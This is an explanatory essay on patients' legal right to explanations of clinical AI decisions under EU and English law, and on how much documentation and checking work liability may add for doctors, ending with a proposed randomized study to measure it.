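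If the lorry driver lived in Ireland and an AI changed his insulin dose without anyone checking it, he would have a good claim to know how the AI reached that dose. If a doctor reviewed and approved the same calculation, the decision would no longer be based solely on automated processing, and his claim would be weaker. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, calls this a paradox because the oversight meant to protect patients may reduce their right to an explanation.

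The paradox is weakest when the doctor's approval is a formality. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A patient could make the same argument about a doctor who approves almost everything an AI recommends. To prove it, the patient would need to know how the doctor reviewed the case, which is another reason to keep records.

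Article 86 of the AI Act gives patients a right to an explanation for the uses of AI listed in Annex III. These include emergency triage but not AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. Ankolekar's description of the Act as giving patients a legal basis to demand explanations therefore applies to only some clinical AI.

Doctors who use AI must still obtain informed consent, so patients get some explanation. In England, doctors must tell patients about significant risks and reasonable alternatives. The lorry driver would learn what insulin could do to him and what else he could try, but not necessarily how the software had calculated his dose. For most shared decisions, knowing the risks and alternatives is more useful than knowing how the software reached its recommendation.

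Explaining the software itself can be difficult. In Ankolekar's example, an AI gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of being cancer and highlights part of the scan. If the patient asks why, the radiologist can point to the highlighted area but can't explain how the AI reached its result. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends, what its confidence means in practice, where it is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are. A hospital could prepare much of this in advance for each tool, so doctors would not have to work it out during appointments.

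### How much extra work has anyone measured?

Estimates of how much work legal responsibility adds are mostly predictions. The closest measurements come from studies designed to answer other questions.

| Possible extra work | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Checking text that needs no correction | Measured indirectly: physicians who changed little in AI-drafted reports still reported no significant time saving |
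| Recording why the doctor accepted or overrode advice | Predicted by Toro-Tobon and colleagues and Berz; no timings |
| Reassuring a patient after an override | Patients' reactions measured in an online experiment, but not the time needed to reassure them |
| Explaining how the AI works | Predicted by Ankolekar; no timings |
| Training, monitoring and keeping logs | Required by the AI Act, with no figures for staff hours |
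| Worrying about blame | Reported in interviews and surveys, but not separated from other causes of stress |

The survey of Chinese physicians linked burnout with seeing AI as risky but could not show which came first. The doctors in the Shared CAIRE simulations felt responsible for the AI's decisions, but nobody measured how much time this added to each case.

It is also hard to say how much of the work is due to liability. A conscientious doctor would check a recommended warfarin dose even if she couldn't be sued, because she doesn't want the patient to bleed, but she might not write three paragraphs explaining why she accepted it. Reforming the law could therefore reduce the documentation without affecting the checking.

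Researchers could test whether liability adds work by giving clinicians the same cases and AI recommendations, and telling a randomly chosen half that the supplier would share liability for any error. They could then compare how long the two groups spent checking and writing, how often they overrode the AI, and how many of its errors they caught. If the clinicians with shared liability wrote shorter notes and caught just as many errors, the extra writing had been defensive. If they wrote shorter notes but missed more errors, some of the time they saved had been needed to protect patients.
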